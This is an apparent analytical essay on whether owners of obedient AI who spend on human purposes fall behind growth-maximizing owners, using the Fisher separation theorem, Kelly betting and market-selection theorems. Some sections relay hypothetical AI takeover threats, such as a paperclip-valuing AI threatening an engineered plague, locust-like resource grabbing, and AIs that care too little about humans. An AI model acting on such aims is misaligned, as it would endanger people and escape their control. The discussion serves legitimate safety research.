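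Suppose two owners have £100 each and the same opportunity to turn £60 into £84 after a year, and both can borrow or lend at 5 per cent. The £84 is worth £80 today, so both should invest. An owner who wants to spend everything now can invest £60, borrow £80 against the proceeds and spend £120, instead of the £100 she would have had without investing. An owner who prefers to wait can invest £60, lend the other £40 and have £126 next year.

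This is the Fisher separation theorem, under which an owner first makes the investments with the highest present value, then borrows or lends so that she can spend when she wants. A human-centred owner can therefore give her AI the same investment orders as a growth maximizer and earn the same return. But owners who earn the same return can still keep different amounts. After a year, the patient owner in the example has £126 and the impatient one has nothing. The human-centred owner is still at a disadvantage, but only because of her spending.

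The theorem, as the economist Jack Hirshleifer stated it, requires perfect competition and complete markets (quoted in Econlib, 2019). If the impatient owner couldn't borrow, she would have to choose between the investment and her present needs, and her tastes would affect what she earned. Much the same happens if borrowing costs more than lending pays. Large owners can usually borrow against their capital, so this problem mainly affects small owners.

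A reader of the Econlib article objected that money cannot buy everything back. A farmer who works every day until he is 70 and then sells the farm has a large bank balance, a worn-out body and no friends. Obedient AI solves part of this problem, because the machines do the work and the owner has her evenings free. It doesn't help with an elderly parent who needs care this year.

The other important condition is that making money must not itself cause the harm the owner cares about. This holds in the same article's example, where the investor Kevin O'Leary objects to a chief executive who wants to give $100 million of company money to a charity, because the company could instead pay out the profits and let each shareholder choose a charity. The money does the same good whether the company or a shareholder donates it. Owners cannot separate making money from doing good in this way if they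 object to how the money is made.

### What scruples cost

*Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (Hart and Zingales, 2017) examines this failure. Milton Friedman had argued that companies should make money and leave ethics to individuals and governments. Hart and Zingales find his argument powerful when applied to charity, but not where profit and damage come from the same act and nobody can cheaply undo the damage. Suppose a mine earns an extra £10 million a year by polluting a river. If cleaning the river costs £4 million a year, an owner who loves rivers should pollute, clean up and keep the difference. If no amount of money can restore the river, she has to choose between the river and the £10 million.

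Scruples that lower an owner's rate of return leave her further behind her rival every year. Suppose two owners start with equal fortunes and reinvest everything, but her scruples lower her return to 6 per cent while he earns 7. After a century she has about 39 per cent as much as he does. If she had instead given away a tenth of her fortune once, at the start, and then matched his return, she would always have 90 per cent as much.

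She may also lose control of the firm. According to Altiorem's summary of the paper, when a founder takes a firm public and can choose between a clean method and a more profitable dirty one, hostile takeovers can cause an "amoral drift". If the firm is worth £100 million clean and £120 million dirty, a raider can offer £110 million and still gain. Each small shareholder may sell because a single refusal wouldn't change the outcome. An owner who holds the whole firm can turn the raider down, so the drift mainly threatens scrupulous people who share ownership with many others.

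Christiano concedes that strong preferences about how to acquire resources probably violate the strategy-stealing assumption, unless the majority can agree to crush anyone unscrupulous. He expects most short-term preferences to be compatible with acquiring and defending resources, so he doubts the effect will be large, though he isn't confident. His view seems reasonable for ordinary honesty, which customers and courts reward, but it is less convincing when an owner objects to something a whole industry depends on.

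Joe Carlsmith's 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?* distinguishes this problem from the difficulty of making AI obey. A perfectly obedient AI is still at a disadvantage if its owner forbids it to lie or exploit people and a rival's owner does not. Carlsmith warns against taking comfort from the success of liberal societies, because the evidence spans only about a hundred years and covers few of the possible political arrangements.

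### Spending on present needs

In Christiano's best-known example, an AI devotes all of its 1 per cent of resources to influencing the future, while humans devote only a tenth of their 99 per cent to it and use the rest for ordinary spending. The AI could then end up with about 10 per cent of the influence. The exact figure is 1 divided by 10.9, or a little over 9 per cent.

Christiano calls this a one-time advantage, which is true only if people never spend what they set aside for the long term. He divides each person's preferences into those about the long term and those about everything else, and lets only the long-term part compete. In effect, humanity puts a tenth of its wealth into an untouched fund, which grows as fast as the AI's wealth. People who live off a single fortune draw on it every year, so their disadvantage compounds.

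*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) reaches a similar result for AIs that have goals of their own. In its model, several AIs each give part of their resources to humans and grow in proportion to what they keep. If even one of them cares too little about humans, the share that humans receive falls within a finite time to a level that leaves them no better off than before AI. If the AIs are replaced with owners, the same arithmetic lets a single growth maximizer outgrow any number of generous owners if nobody stops him.

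### Lives and minds to protect

People want to stay alive, and they may need to stay alive to work out what they want and tell their AI. Christiano points out that an AI that cares only about paperclips could therefore threaten humans with an engineered plague, or ruin the ecosystems they live on, and humans couldn't make the same threat in return. A human growth maximizer also has a body, so he would hesitate to poison the air. But he has only himself to protect, while an owner with human ends may want to protect a family, a town or everyone.

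This disadvantage compounds if owners must pay for protection every year, as they would to guard a large population against every new weapon. A shelter with a fixed price is a one-off expense that matters less as a fortune grows. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson suggests that, at worst, people could sit in a bunker, or exist as software, while their AI delegates fought, and then take control of the delegates' resources. Christiano thinks something like this could work but that most people would hate a world that made it necessary. The arrangement would also defeat much of the purpose for an owner who wants people to live well in the meantime.

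Obedience makes persuasion more dangerous in one respect, because a rival who changes what an owner wants also changes what her AI does, without having to defeat the AI or kill her. She could defend herself by talking to other people only under tightly controlled conditions. This would cost money and leave her with less company, and Christiano expects many people to find it harder to bear than physical isolation.

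Some aims may also be easier to argue for than others. Christiano imagines a world in which people are more easily persuaded to maximize the complexity of the universe than to pursue something subtler. Making a fortune grow is at least as simple an aim, and success at it is easy to display. When an owner converts to it, the human-centred side loses that owner's whole fortune once, but the losses compound if converts use their money to win over others. Growth maximizers can be persuaded too, so the direction of the drift depends on which message spreads better, and Christiano offers no evidence on that.

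### Reckless gambles and threats

An owner who doesn't care whether the world survives can profit from dangerous methods that a careful owner would avoid. Christiano doubts that this matters much, because he thinks it is easier to destroy the world on purpose than by accident. A growth maximizer also has reason to be careful, since extinction would end the growth.

However, if he owns 1 per cent of the world and takes a gamble that endangers all of it, he collects the entire profit while risking mostly other people's property. He has no such advantage when he gambles with only his own fortune. Lukas Finnveden, commenting on Christiano's essay, notes that small groups have less reason to contribute to public goods such as avoiding extinction, yet benefit as much as anyone from larger groups' contributions. An owner who repeatedly free-rides in this way gains an advantage that compounds until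 a gamble goes wrong.

Threats can shift influence much faster. In Christiano's example, 99 per cent of agents hold one set of values and 1 per cent hold another, and the minority threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half. The majority can't copy this by splitting into 99 groups that each demand half, because at most two groups can get half. Taylor's proof doesn't apply because it assumes a fixed total, which the minority threatens to destroy. Christiano has no firm view of how serious the problem is but can imagine it being a big deal.

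An owner who gives in to the threat loses 49 per cent of everything once, but may invite another demand. A growth maximizer's threat should be less believable than one from someone indifferent to ruin, because he would lose everything he wants by carrying it out. Obedient AI could make the threat more believable if he orders the AI to carry it out whatever happens and then gives up the power to cancel the order.

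### Simple goals and wasteful growth

Agents with simple, explicit goals may find it easier to work together. Christiano worries that AIs could agree on an exact compromise between their goals and run a very efficient joint enterprise, while humans who don't yet know what they want argue about how to govern theirs. If the AIs' enterprise earns a higher return every year, its advantage compounds.

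This seems weaker among human owners. Two growth maximizers may give their AIs identical instructions and still be rivals, since each wants the wealth for himself. Human-centred owners who disagree about opera and football can still invest together and divide the profits. Christiano suggests this, along with votes that could block certain uses of the money and lotteries that concentrate influence in one winner. He doesn't expect the problem to be large.

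Carlsmith describes a different advantage that comes with what he calls "locust-like" values. A locust wants to grow and consume resources as fast as possible, for no further purpose. It might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent sooner. An owner who wants to use the galaxy for anything, even paperclips, can't copy this strategy without destroying the galaxy she wanted to use. If each gain in speed helps to win the next galaxy, the locust's advantage compounds.

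Rivals who both dislike the waste could agree to stop it, but a locust has no reason to agree because it wants the burning. A human growth maximizer resembles a locust only if he values growth for its own sake. If he grows to be safe or admired, the others have something to offer him. The danger also depends on how hard it is to take territory from others. One reader of Carlsmith's talk gave defenders perhaps an 80 per cent chance of having the advantage in space, and on that basis guessed that letting locusts spread freely would reduce the future's value by about a fifth.

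### Would the AI respect its owner's mistakes?

All of this assumes that owners give sensible orders. The computer engineer Wei Dai doubted this in the comments on Christiano's essay, replying to the passage about the 1 per cent that becomes 10. On reflection, people might wish they had cared more about the long term, but an AI that respects their present wishes will let them spend anyway. That could lose a large part of the future's potential value.

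Dai generalized the point, arguing that people make many mistakes compared with an ideal strategist who fully understood their goals. Christiano wanted AI to be "corrigible", which roughly means that it keeps its user informed, in control and able to correct it. Dai argued that an AI that defers to its user's short-term preferences will also defer to her mistakes, and so will lose ground to an AI that plans for a distant goal without waiting for anyone's approval.

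Christiano answered that he had in mind something like "Make me money, and then make sure that I remain in control", rather than a narrow order such as starting a car company because car companies are said to be profitable. The AI would then choose the business, so the user's ignorance of business wouldn't matter. Dai replied that Christiano's earlier writings described much narrower preferences, such as arranging an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. He suspected that Christiano relied on narrow preferences when arguing that the AI was safe and on broad ones when arguing that it could compete. Christiano said that the narrow designs were steps in training, and that the AI people finally used would learn from a more capable one. By preferences he meant what the user would want after thinking it over, not what she happened to say.

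Dai also compared the user to someone playing chess against a superhuman machine. She may know that her opponent is building a better position but be unable to stop it unless she lets a machine of her own, one that plays only to win, choose every move. Christiano thought that if the user and her AI both understood the argument for gathering whatever resources the rivals were gathering, the AI would gather them too. He then left the discussion for lack of time, and they did not reach agreement.

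Dai's objection is somewhat weaker when both owners are human, because the growth maximizer's AI respects his mistakes too. If he insists on car companies, he will also fall behind. But he has fewer chances to make mistakes, because he can give one broad instruction and leave the AI alone for decades. A human-centred owner has reasons to keep stepping in, such as to pay for a clinic or stop a project that would spoil a valley. Christiano's answer protects her from ignorance of business, but not from spending more than she would have chosen on reflection or vetoing a plan because she misunderstood it.

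### Stopping a growth maximizer instead of copying him

A large group doesn't have to match everything a small one does. At the end of his essay, Christiano points out that a majority can stop a minority from doing something bad. It could, for example, tax savers to take back the advantage they gain by spending nothing. In a keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop in December 2025, Beren Millidge likewise describes how all the other competitors band together to beat one who is taking over.

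Taylor proves that in some games a majority can take nearly everything. Suppose each player picks a number from 1 to 100, and only those who pick the most popular number share the prize. A majority that secretly agrees on a random number will always win, and an outsider has one chance in a hundred of guessing it. The majority therefore gets at least 99 per cent of the prize on average, even if it is barely more than half of the players.

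Carlsmith thinks the best futures would require a lot of this sort of restraint, at least against locusts, although it carries the same risks of tyranny and stagnation as a world government. The players in Taylor's game represent equal amounts of power, not people with one vote each, so growth maximizers would have the majority's advantage if they gained most of the power before the others agreed to stop them.

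## Which investors survive in a competitive market?

If no majority stops growth maximizers, owners compete mainly by saving and investing. Economists have argued since the 1950s about who survives such competition. Armen Alchian wrote in 1950 that firms that make a profit survive, even if they were lucky or don't understand why they are profitable, and firms that make losses disappear. Milton Friedman went further in 1953. He argued that firms that happen to maximize their returns gain the resources to expand while the rest lose theirs, so economists can describe the survivors as if they all maximized profit on purpose.

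Armen Alchian, in a passage quoted in *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley 2007), compared competition to a race that the fastest runner wins "even if all the competitors loaf". Selection among owners of obedient AI therefore doesn't require any owner to maximize growth perfectly. If every owner spends lavishly, the one who spends slightly less still grows richer relative to the others.

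Friedman's conclusion can fail when profits vary at random. Blume and Easley describe a model by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner in which investors want to maximize expected dividends, with later dividends counting for less. The firm that serves them best pays out everything above a certain level of reserves, so a run of losses will almost certainly bankrupt it eventually. A firm that keeps more in reserve than its investors want has some chance of surviving forever.

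In 1928 the philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey conjectured that if people discounted the future at different rates, society would divide into two classes, with the most patient living in plenty and everyone else at subsistence. The economist Robert Becker proved a version of this in 1980. In his model, every household earns wages and none can borrow against future wages. In the long run, the return on capital equals the discount rate of the most patient household. Saving at that return isn't worthwhile for anyone less patient, so the other households run down what they own and then live on their wages, which would almost disappear under full automation.

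### The Kelly rule

Patience affects how much an owner reinvests, but her fortune also depends on how much risk she takes. Suppose a bet pays even money and wins 60 per cent of the time. A gambler who stakes a fraction f of her wealth multiplies that wealth by 1 + f when she wins and by 1 − f when she loses. Over many rounds, her wealth grows at an average rate of

g(f) = 0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f).

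The growth rate is highest when she stakes 20 per cent, which is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. This is the Kelly rule for an even-money bet. John Kelly published the general method in 1956.

| Share of wealth staked | Long-run growth per round | Wealth after 100 rounds with 60 wins | Growth of expected wealth per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5% | 4.5 times the start | 2% |
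| 20% | 2.0% | 7.5 times the start | 4% |
| 40% | −0.2% | 0.78 times the start | 8% |

The gambler who stakes 40 per cent has the highest expected wealth but almost certainly ends up poorer. The expectation is high because it includes a few extremely lucky outcomes.

In 1991 Bradford De Long and colleagues used a similar contrast to argue that overconfident investors could survive as a group even if each of them probably failed. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, reject this argument. The argument works if the number of overconfident investors becomes infinite before time passes, because someone is then always lucky enough to survive. But with any fixed number of them, however large, they all eventually fail.

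An owner who is far behind may still have a reason to take more risk than the Kelly rule recommends. Trammell and Patel suggest that someone who starts with little but wants a large share of the future should invest unusually boldly because she has no other hope of catching up, though they add that she will probably go bust.

### Trading against people with other beliefs

Kelly's gambler faces fixed odds, but in a market the odds depend on what other people believe and how much money they have. Blume and Easley studied this case in 1992, assuming that everyone saved the same fraction of wealth and asking which way of investing would win. They found that the winning rule is to maximize the expected logarithm of next period's wealth, as the Kelly rule does. If just one trader follows this rule, that trader eventually owns everything. But if nobody follows it, the best forecaster may not win,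 as Sandroni points out in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (2000).

Suppose two owners with equal fortunes trade claims on a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time. One owner knows this and the other thinks the coin is fair. Each divides her investment between heads and tails in proportion to the probability she gives each. The price of a claim that pays £1 on heads is the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth, so it starts at 55p. If the coin lands heads, the accurate owner's share of their combined wealth rises from 50 to about 54.5 per cent. If it lands tails, her share falls to about 44.4 per cent, but heads is more likely, so she gains over time.

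The wealth shares change exactly as a statistician's confidence in the two beliefs would change under Bayes' rule. The logarithm of the ratio between the two fortunes moves in the accurate owner's favour by an average of

I = 0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.020

per toss. This quantity is the relative entropy, which measures how far a belief is from the truth. It equals the growth rate from the Kelly bet because someone who thinks the coin is fair sees no reason to bet at even odds. Her wealth stands still while the Kelly gambler's grows by about 2 per cent a round.

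Accuracy can't make up for a large difference in saving. If the accurate owner saves 95 per cent of her wealth each round and the mistaken one saves 98 per cent, the extra saving is worth about 0.031 a round, which is enough for the mistaken owner to win.

### Who survives when people choose how much to save?

The 1992 result takes saving as given. Sandroni lets people choose how much to save as well as what to invest in, and so does *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley 2006). Both assume complete markets, in which people can trade claims on any event at any date. Blume and Easley also assume that total resources always stay between a floor above zero and a ceiling. An owner survives if her spending doesn't fall towards zero in the long run.

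Under these conditions, survival depends only on patience and the accuracy of beliefs. Let β be the weight an owner gives to spending next period compared with spending now. Let I be the relative entropy of her beliefs, which is zero if they are correct. Her survival index is

s = ln β − I.

Anyone whose index is below the highest in the market vanishes.

Suppose one owner has β = 0.98 but believes a coin is fair when it actually lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Her index is −0.0202 − 0.0201, or −0.0403. Another owner has accurate beliefs but β = 0.96, so his index is −0.0408 and the mistaken owner narrowly wins. Her error lowers her index about as much as reducing β by 0.02 would.

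The proof explains why attitude to risk has no effect on who survives. Each owner plans her spending so that the last pound she spends in any situation is worth its price to her. Two owners who face the same prices must therefore satisfy

u₁′(c₁) / u₂′(c₂) = K × (β₂/β₁)ᵗ × P₂/P₁.

Here u′(c) is the value of a little more spending to an owner who already spends c, and t is the number of periods so far. K is a constant that depends on the owners' starting positions, and P is the probability that each owner gave in advance to the events that then happened. If the second owner has the higher index, the right-hand side grows without limit. She can't spend more than the whole economy produces, so u₂′ can't fall to zero. Therefore u₁′ must grow without limit, which happens only if the first owner's spending falls to zero. The shape of his preferences affects only how fast it falls.

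This seems to conflict with the Kelly rule, because a cautious owner who bets too little earns a lower return. But she can also save more, and under the usual assumptions about preferences, the extra saving makes up for her lower return. *Survival in speculative markets* (Dindo, 2019) separates the decision about when to spend from the decision about which events to bet on. Trammell and Patel assume that everyone saves at the same rate when they predict that Kelly-like investors will end up with nearly everything, so their prediction is closer to Blume and Easley's 1992 result than to the later theorem.

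An owner can survive without keeping a steady share of wealth. Suppose a coin is fair, but one owner believes it lands heads 60 per cent of the time and another believes it lands heads 40 per cent of the time. They are equally patient and equally wrong, so both survive. But a run of heads enriches the first owner, and a run of tails enriches the second. After 100 tosses, one could easily own more than fifty times as much as the other.

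### What changes when the economy grows

An economy of self-multiplying robots would not have bounded resources, at least for a long time. In a growing economy, survival also depends on how quickly extra spending loses its value to an owner. Economists measure this with a number γ. If γ is 1, doubling an owner's spending halves the value of another pound to her. If γ is 2, doubling it cuts that value to a quarter. When total resources grow at a steady rate g, the survival index becomes

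s = ln β − I − γg.

Economists often call γ relative risk aversion, but Blume and Easley warn that the name is misleading here, because γ would matter even if nothing were uncertain. An owner with a high γ expects to be richer later and to get little from extra spending then, so she spends more now.

Fast growth can let a less patient investor win. Suppose Anna does not discount the future and has a γ of 2, while Ben discounts it by 3 per cent a year and has a γ of 1. Both have accurate beliefs. If the economy grows by 2 per cent a year, Anna's index is −0.04 and Ben's is −0.05, so she wins. If it grows by 30 per cent a year, hers is −0.60 and his is −0.33, so he wins.

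Here selection depends partly on what owners want. Someone who wants a good life for her family may find that a second fortune adds much less than the first. An altruist who wants as many happy lives as possible may value the billionth life as much as the first, which gives her a γ near zero. In a fast-growing economy, both the altruist and an owner who wants ever more monuments to himself have an advantage over the family-minded owner.

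The formula assumes that owners plan to eventually spend everything they have. If the family-minded owner meets all her wants and leaves the surplus invested, it grows like a growth maximizer's fortune.

Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, studies a growing economy in which investors may be wrong about the average growth rate. He also finds that survival depends on accuracy, patience and γ. Investors with incorrect beliefs vanish if everyone has the same preferences, but even slight differences in preferences can let them survive. Yan calls the selection process "excessively slow".

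Selection can be slow because small errors in belief have little effect. If growth varies randomly from year to year and an owner misjudges its average by ω standard deviations, the error lowers her survival index by ω²/2 a year. Suppose average growth is 2 per cent, its standard deviation is 5 percentage points, and she expects 2.5 per cent. Her error is a tenth of a standard deviation, which lowers her index by 0.005 a year. She would offset this if her annual rate of impatience were half a percentage point lower.

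### Why optimists can win

In these models, people spend as they go. *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2003) instead studies traders who spend nothing until a final date, so only their investments determine who gets ahead. This resembles a contest between growth maximizers who reinvest everything.

One trader knows how fast the economy grows on average, while the other is permanently too optimistic or too pessimistic. If γ is 1, the accurate trader follows the Kelly rule and the other vanishes. If γ is above 1, the accurate trader is too cautious to grow his wealth as fast as possible, so moderate optimism can help his rival. With a γ of 2 and an annual standard deviation of 18 per cent, an optimist's wealth outgrows the accurate trader's if he overestimates growth by less than about 6.5 percentage points a year. A pessimist vanishes, as does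 an optimist who overestimates growth by more than that.

An owner of obedient AI doesn't need illusions to do as well. She can order the AI to follow the Kelly rule even if she would dislike the risk. In this model, an owner loses by telling the AI to invest as cautiously as she would herself.

Kogan and colleagues also find that a trader can affect prices after losing nearly all his wealth. In one of their examples, a pessimist keeps betting on disaster. By the hundredth year of a 400-year economy, the accurate trader almost certainly holds nearly all the wealth. Yet the pessimist's bets can still make the stock about five times as volatile as it would be if everyone were accurate. He puts his remaining money on extreme events in which total wealth would be low, so even a small sum considerably changes the price of bets on those events. A shrinking group of human-centred owners would not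 affect prices in this way unless they made similarly extreme bets.

### When people can't trade every risk

Accurate beliefs protect an owner less when some trades are impossible. Blume and Easley construct an example with two equally patient investors who can buy only one asset, which returns two units for each unit invested. One investor knows this, but the other always expects three. Their preferences lead both to save more when they expect a higher return, so the accurate investor saves a quarter of her wealth each period and the optimist saves three-eighths of his. They start with equal wealth and earn the same return, but after ten periods the accurate investor has less than 2 per cent of their combined wealth.

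If she could bet against his forecast, she would win his money. The market offers no such bet, so his mistake costs him nothing and has the same effect as patience. Blume and Easley also describe an example by Pablo Beker and Subir Chattopadhyay in which a trader who is both accurate and relatively patient is driven out. But *Market Competition and Selection* reports Sandroni's observation that even in incomplete markets, selection favours traders who have accurate beliefs and maximize the expected logarithm of wealth.

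Incomplete markets matter for the owners of AI because the best investments may be closed to most people. Trammell and Patel report that private companies' share of American corporate capital rose from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent today. They attribute the rise mainly to the growing value of technology that outsiders can't easily assess. An owner who couldn't buy into such companies might fall behind a less patient owner who could.

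### Can the poorer side recover?

Most of this work uses one number for both an owner's dislike of risk and her dislike of spending that varies over time. Borovička (2013, final version 2020), in *Survival and long-run dynamics with heterogeneous beliefs under recursive preferences*, lets the two differ by adding a second number, the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which measures how readily people postpone spending when the return on saving rises. Borovička finds that people with wrong beliefs can then survive for ever alongside people with accurate beliefs, or even come to dominate them.

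QuantEcon's *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences*, a lecture on the paper, divides the result into three effects. Optimists hold more risky assets and earn the extra return those assets pay on average. Large bets make wealth more volatile, which lowers its long-run growth. People who expect a high return also change how much they save, and they save more when the elasticity is above one.

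Suppose economic growth has an annual standard deviation of 2 percentage points. One owner knows the average growth rate, and another overestimates it by half a percentage point. Both have a relative risk aversion of 5 and an elasticity of 1.5. By the lecture's formulas, if either owner has almost nothing, that owner's fortune grows about 0.8 per cent a year faster than the other's, so neither can eliminate the other.

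The poorer owner recovers because the richer one sets the prices. Those prices look wrong to the poorer owner, who expects high returns from trading at them and so saves more. This happens whether or not the poorer owner's beliefs are accurate. QuantEcon shows that both can survive only if relative risk aversion is greater than one divided by the elasticity.

This is the most encouraging result for an owner who is falling behind, but all three effects disappear if two owners hold the same beliefs. An impatient owner whose AI agrees with everyone else's therefore can't expect prices to stop her from falling behind.

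### If every owner has an equally good adviser

Trammell and Patel expect investing talent to stop mattering once AI does the investing, because owners who spend the same amount on advice will get equally good advice. If all the AIs reach the same beliefs, I is the same for every owner and cancels out when their indices are compared. With complete markets and bounded resources, survival then depends only on patience. In a growing economy, it also depends on γ. If owners all save the same fraction, they can differ only in how much risk they take.

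Obedience by itself doesn't guarantee equal beliefs. An owner may order the AI to keep her money in gold or in the family firm, whatever it forecasts. She bears the cost of her mistake, however good the AI is. It would serve her better if she told it what she wanted the money for and let it judge the investments.

Wealth could also be an advantage. Trammell and Patel note that richer owners can afford better advice for each pound they invest if managing a thousand times as much money requires less than a thousand times as much advice. Early on, a trading firm with years of private research might also beat an ordinary investor who spends the same amount on AI, but Trammell and Patel expect this lead to fade as old knowledge becomes less relevant.

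Work on learning suggests that such a lead would matter less than a permanent error. Blume and Easley consider traders who start without knowing the truth and learn from what happens. If two traders are equally patient, the one with more unknown quantities to estimate learns more slowly and eventually vanishes. But with logarithmic preferences, each extra unknown divides her relative wealth by a factor that grows only roughly as the square root of time, reaching about 10 after 100 periods and 100 after 10,000. A permanent error that costs 2 per cent a period would divide her relative wealth by about 7 after 100 periods, but by a number with at least 87 digits after 10,000.

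A poorly advised owner might also learn from prices. If prices reveal everything that better-informed traders know, their information gives them no advantage. Prices may reveal less in practice, but informed traders also have to pay for their information. Emanuela Sciubba found in 2005 that uninformed traders survive in a model that includes this cost. An owner who buys a broad fund and leaves the research to others may therefore keep up with owners who pay for elaborate advice, provided the fund includes the investments that grow fastest.

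### Patience and human ends

In an economy with bounded resources, the survival index does not depend on what an owner buys. If two owners are equally patient and have equally accurate beliefs, but one wants to pay for nurses and the other for yachts, neither drives the other out. If the owner paying for nurses is slightly more patient, that owner drives out the yacht buyer. Selection for patience, which Christiano also expected, is therefore not the same as selection against human ends.

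The distinction is less clear in a growing economy, because γ depends on what people want. Owners who care about a limited number of people may have a higher γ than owners who want as much of something as possible. That puts many ordinary human purposes at a disadvantage but favours some forms of altruism.

The theorem doesn't cover a pure growth maximizer, because it assumes that everyone saves in order to spend and that together they spend everything the economy produces. It predicts who will do the spending, but it can't show that spending will disappear. An owner who never intends to spend is closer to the savers in Blume and Easley's 1992 model, who follow fixed rules and need no purpose for their money. If his investments are as good as everyone else's, his wealth will outgrow that of anyone who regularly spends part of hers.

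## How fast do owners who spend lose ground?

*It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, by Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten, summarizes an argument that full automation would freeze the distribution of wealth. Wages and new businesses would no longer change anyone's position, and equally good AI advice would earn everyone the same return, so every fortune would grow at the same rate. Even if the economy grew spectacularly, an owner who started with a millionth of the world's wealth would still have a millionth centuries later. Alexander found the argument in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, although its author has since added that inequality between people was not the main concern.

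Equal returns don't produce equal growth unless owners also spend alike. Let r be the return and x the fraction of her wealth that an owner spends in a year, so that her fortune grows at the rate r − x. The growth rate of a ratio is the growth rate of the top minus the growth rate of the bottom. The ratio of one owner's wealth to another's, W₂/W₁, therefore grows at the rate

(r₂ − r₁) − (x₂ − x₁).

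Giving both owners equally good advice can at best reduce the first bracket to zero. The second bracket is zero only if both owners spend the same fraction of their wealth, which is why Trammell and Patel had to assume equal saving to describe a stable level of inequality. If the second owner's growth rate is lower than the first's by a constant d, her relative wealth halves every 0.69/d years (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2).

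Alexander himself offers a counterexample. Suppose invested money grows a thousandfold in a year and everyone receives a basic income of $50,000. Someone who invests half of it has $25 million a year later, while friends who spent all of theirs have only the next payment. In the same year, a billionaire who spends nothing becomes a trillionaire. The thrifty recipient is now far richer than her friends, but she has one forty-thousandth of the billionaire's wealth, and that ratio will stay about the same if both carry on in the same way.

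### Three ways to set a budget

Compare an owner who reinvests everything with three others who start with the same wealth and earn the same return:

- the wealth spender spends 3 per cent of her wealth each year;
- the income spender spends a fifth of her income;
- the fixed-sum spender spends the same amount every year, equal to 3 per cent of the wealth she started with.

The table gives each spender's wealth relative to the reinvestor's. Both returns compound continuously, so earnings start earning returns immediately. At a return of 100 per cent a year, a fully reinvested fortune grows about 2.7-fold in a year and doubles in a little over eight months.

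| Owner | At a 5% return | At a 100% return |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth spender | Halves every 23 years | Halves every 23 years |
| Income spender | Halves every 69 years | Halves every 3.5 years |
| Fixed-sum spender | Falls towards 40% and stays there | Falls towards 97% and stays there |

The wealth spender's fortune grows three percentage points more slowly than the reinvestor's whatever the return, so she loses the same ground each year. American foundations come close to this pattern, because the law typically requires them to spend at least 5 per cent of their assets annually. A foundation that spent exactly that much would halve relative to a reinvestor every 14 years. Trammell and Patel call the requirement close to meaningless once interest rates are many times higher than 5 per cent. At such rates it would hardly slow the foundation's growth, but the foundation would still lose as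 much ground each year as it does at today's returns.

The income spender spends a fifth of her income, which is 1 per cent of her wealth at a 5 per cent return and 20 per cent at a 100 per cent return. Each time the reinvestor's fortune doubles, hers grows only 1.74-fold, so she falls to half his wealth after five of his doublings. At a higher return those doublings come sooner, so she falls behind him faster.

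The fixed-sum spender can set aside an endowment on the first day that will pay for everything she ever buys. To yield 3 per cent of her starting wealth for ever, the endowment must be 3%/r of that wealth. This is 60 per cent of her fortune at a return of 5 per cent, but only 3 per cent of it at a return of 100 per cent. She never touches the rest, which keeps pace with the reinvestor's money. In full, her relative wealth after t years is

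1 − (0.03/r)(1 − e^(−rt)).

Faster growth helps her because her budget stays the same while the endowment she needs shrinks. If the return were always below 3 per cent, she would eventually run out of money however large her endowment.

She doesn't need the fast growth to last. Suppose returns are 100 per cent for ten years and 4 per cent after that. By the end of the ten years she has more than 20,000 times the fortune she started with, and she can fund the same budget permanently with less than that starting fortune. This matters if returns eventually fall, as Albrecht expects.

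Growth maximizers could start with a small share of the economy and still come to own most of it. Suppose they start with 1 per cent of all wealth. They own half once everyone else's wealth, relative to theirs, has halved about 6.6 times. That takes about 150 years if everyone else is a wealth spender. If everyone else is an income spender, it takes about 460 years at a return of 5 per cent and 23 years at 100 per cent. If everyone else is a fixed-sum spender, the growth maximizers never reach half, and their share levels off at about 2.5 per cent at a return of 5 per cent and barely above 1 per cent at 100 per cent.

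### When the price of human help rises

An owner with human ends may not be able to keep to a fixed budget. A family can use only so many teachers and nurses, but their price may rise. The researcher Damon Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, expects human services to become expensive relative to manufactured goods. Trammell similarly says, in Patel's interview with him and Imas, that one robot this year may become many next year, while the number of ballerinas stays the same.

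If the price of what the fixed-sum spender buys rises at a rate p, she needs an endowment of 3%/(r − p) of her starting wealth. At a return r of 100 per cent, that is 6 per cent of her wealth if the price rises at 50 per cent a year and 30 per cent if it rises at 90. At 97 per cent she needs all of it, which makes her a wealth spender, whose relative wealth halves every 23 years. An owner who insists on human musicians could therefore lose far more ground than one content with machine-made comforts, even if both began with the same modest budget.

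Owners who start investing late also lose more ground when growth is fast. An owner who leaves her money idle for a year loses about 5 per cent of her relative wealth when others earn 5 per cent, and 63 per cent when they earn 100 per cent. The loss doesn't grow once she begins to invest. Binder applies the same arithmetic to countries: if output doubles every year, a country with a two-year head start produces four times as much as one that started later.

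### What would a rational spender do?

Besides his conjecture about patience, Frank Ramsey worked out how much a nation should save. The modern version of his rule uses γ, which again measures how quickly extra spending loses its value to an owner, and ρ, her discount rate. A pound that she invests grows at the rate r, but she values the later spending less by ρ a year. Waiting therefore pays as long as the value of another pound to her falls more slowly than r − ρ. If her spending grows at a rate g, that value falls at γg. She does best when the two are equal, so

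g = (r − ρ)/γ.

With a constant return, her wealth grows at the same rate as her spending. The fraction of wealth she spends each year is therefore

x = r − g = ρ/γ + (1 − 1/γ)r.

A rational spender therefore spends a fixed fraction of her wealth, which is the first term, plus a fixed fraction of her income, which is the second. If γ is 1, the second term vanishes, and someone with a discount rate of 3 per cent spends 3 per cent of her wealth whatever the return. If γ is 1.25 and she doesn't discount the future, she spends a fifth of her income. No value of γ produces a fixed-sum spender, who would have to stop wanting more once she reached a certain standard of living.

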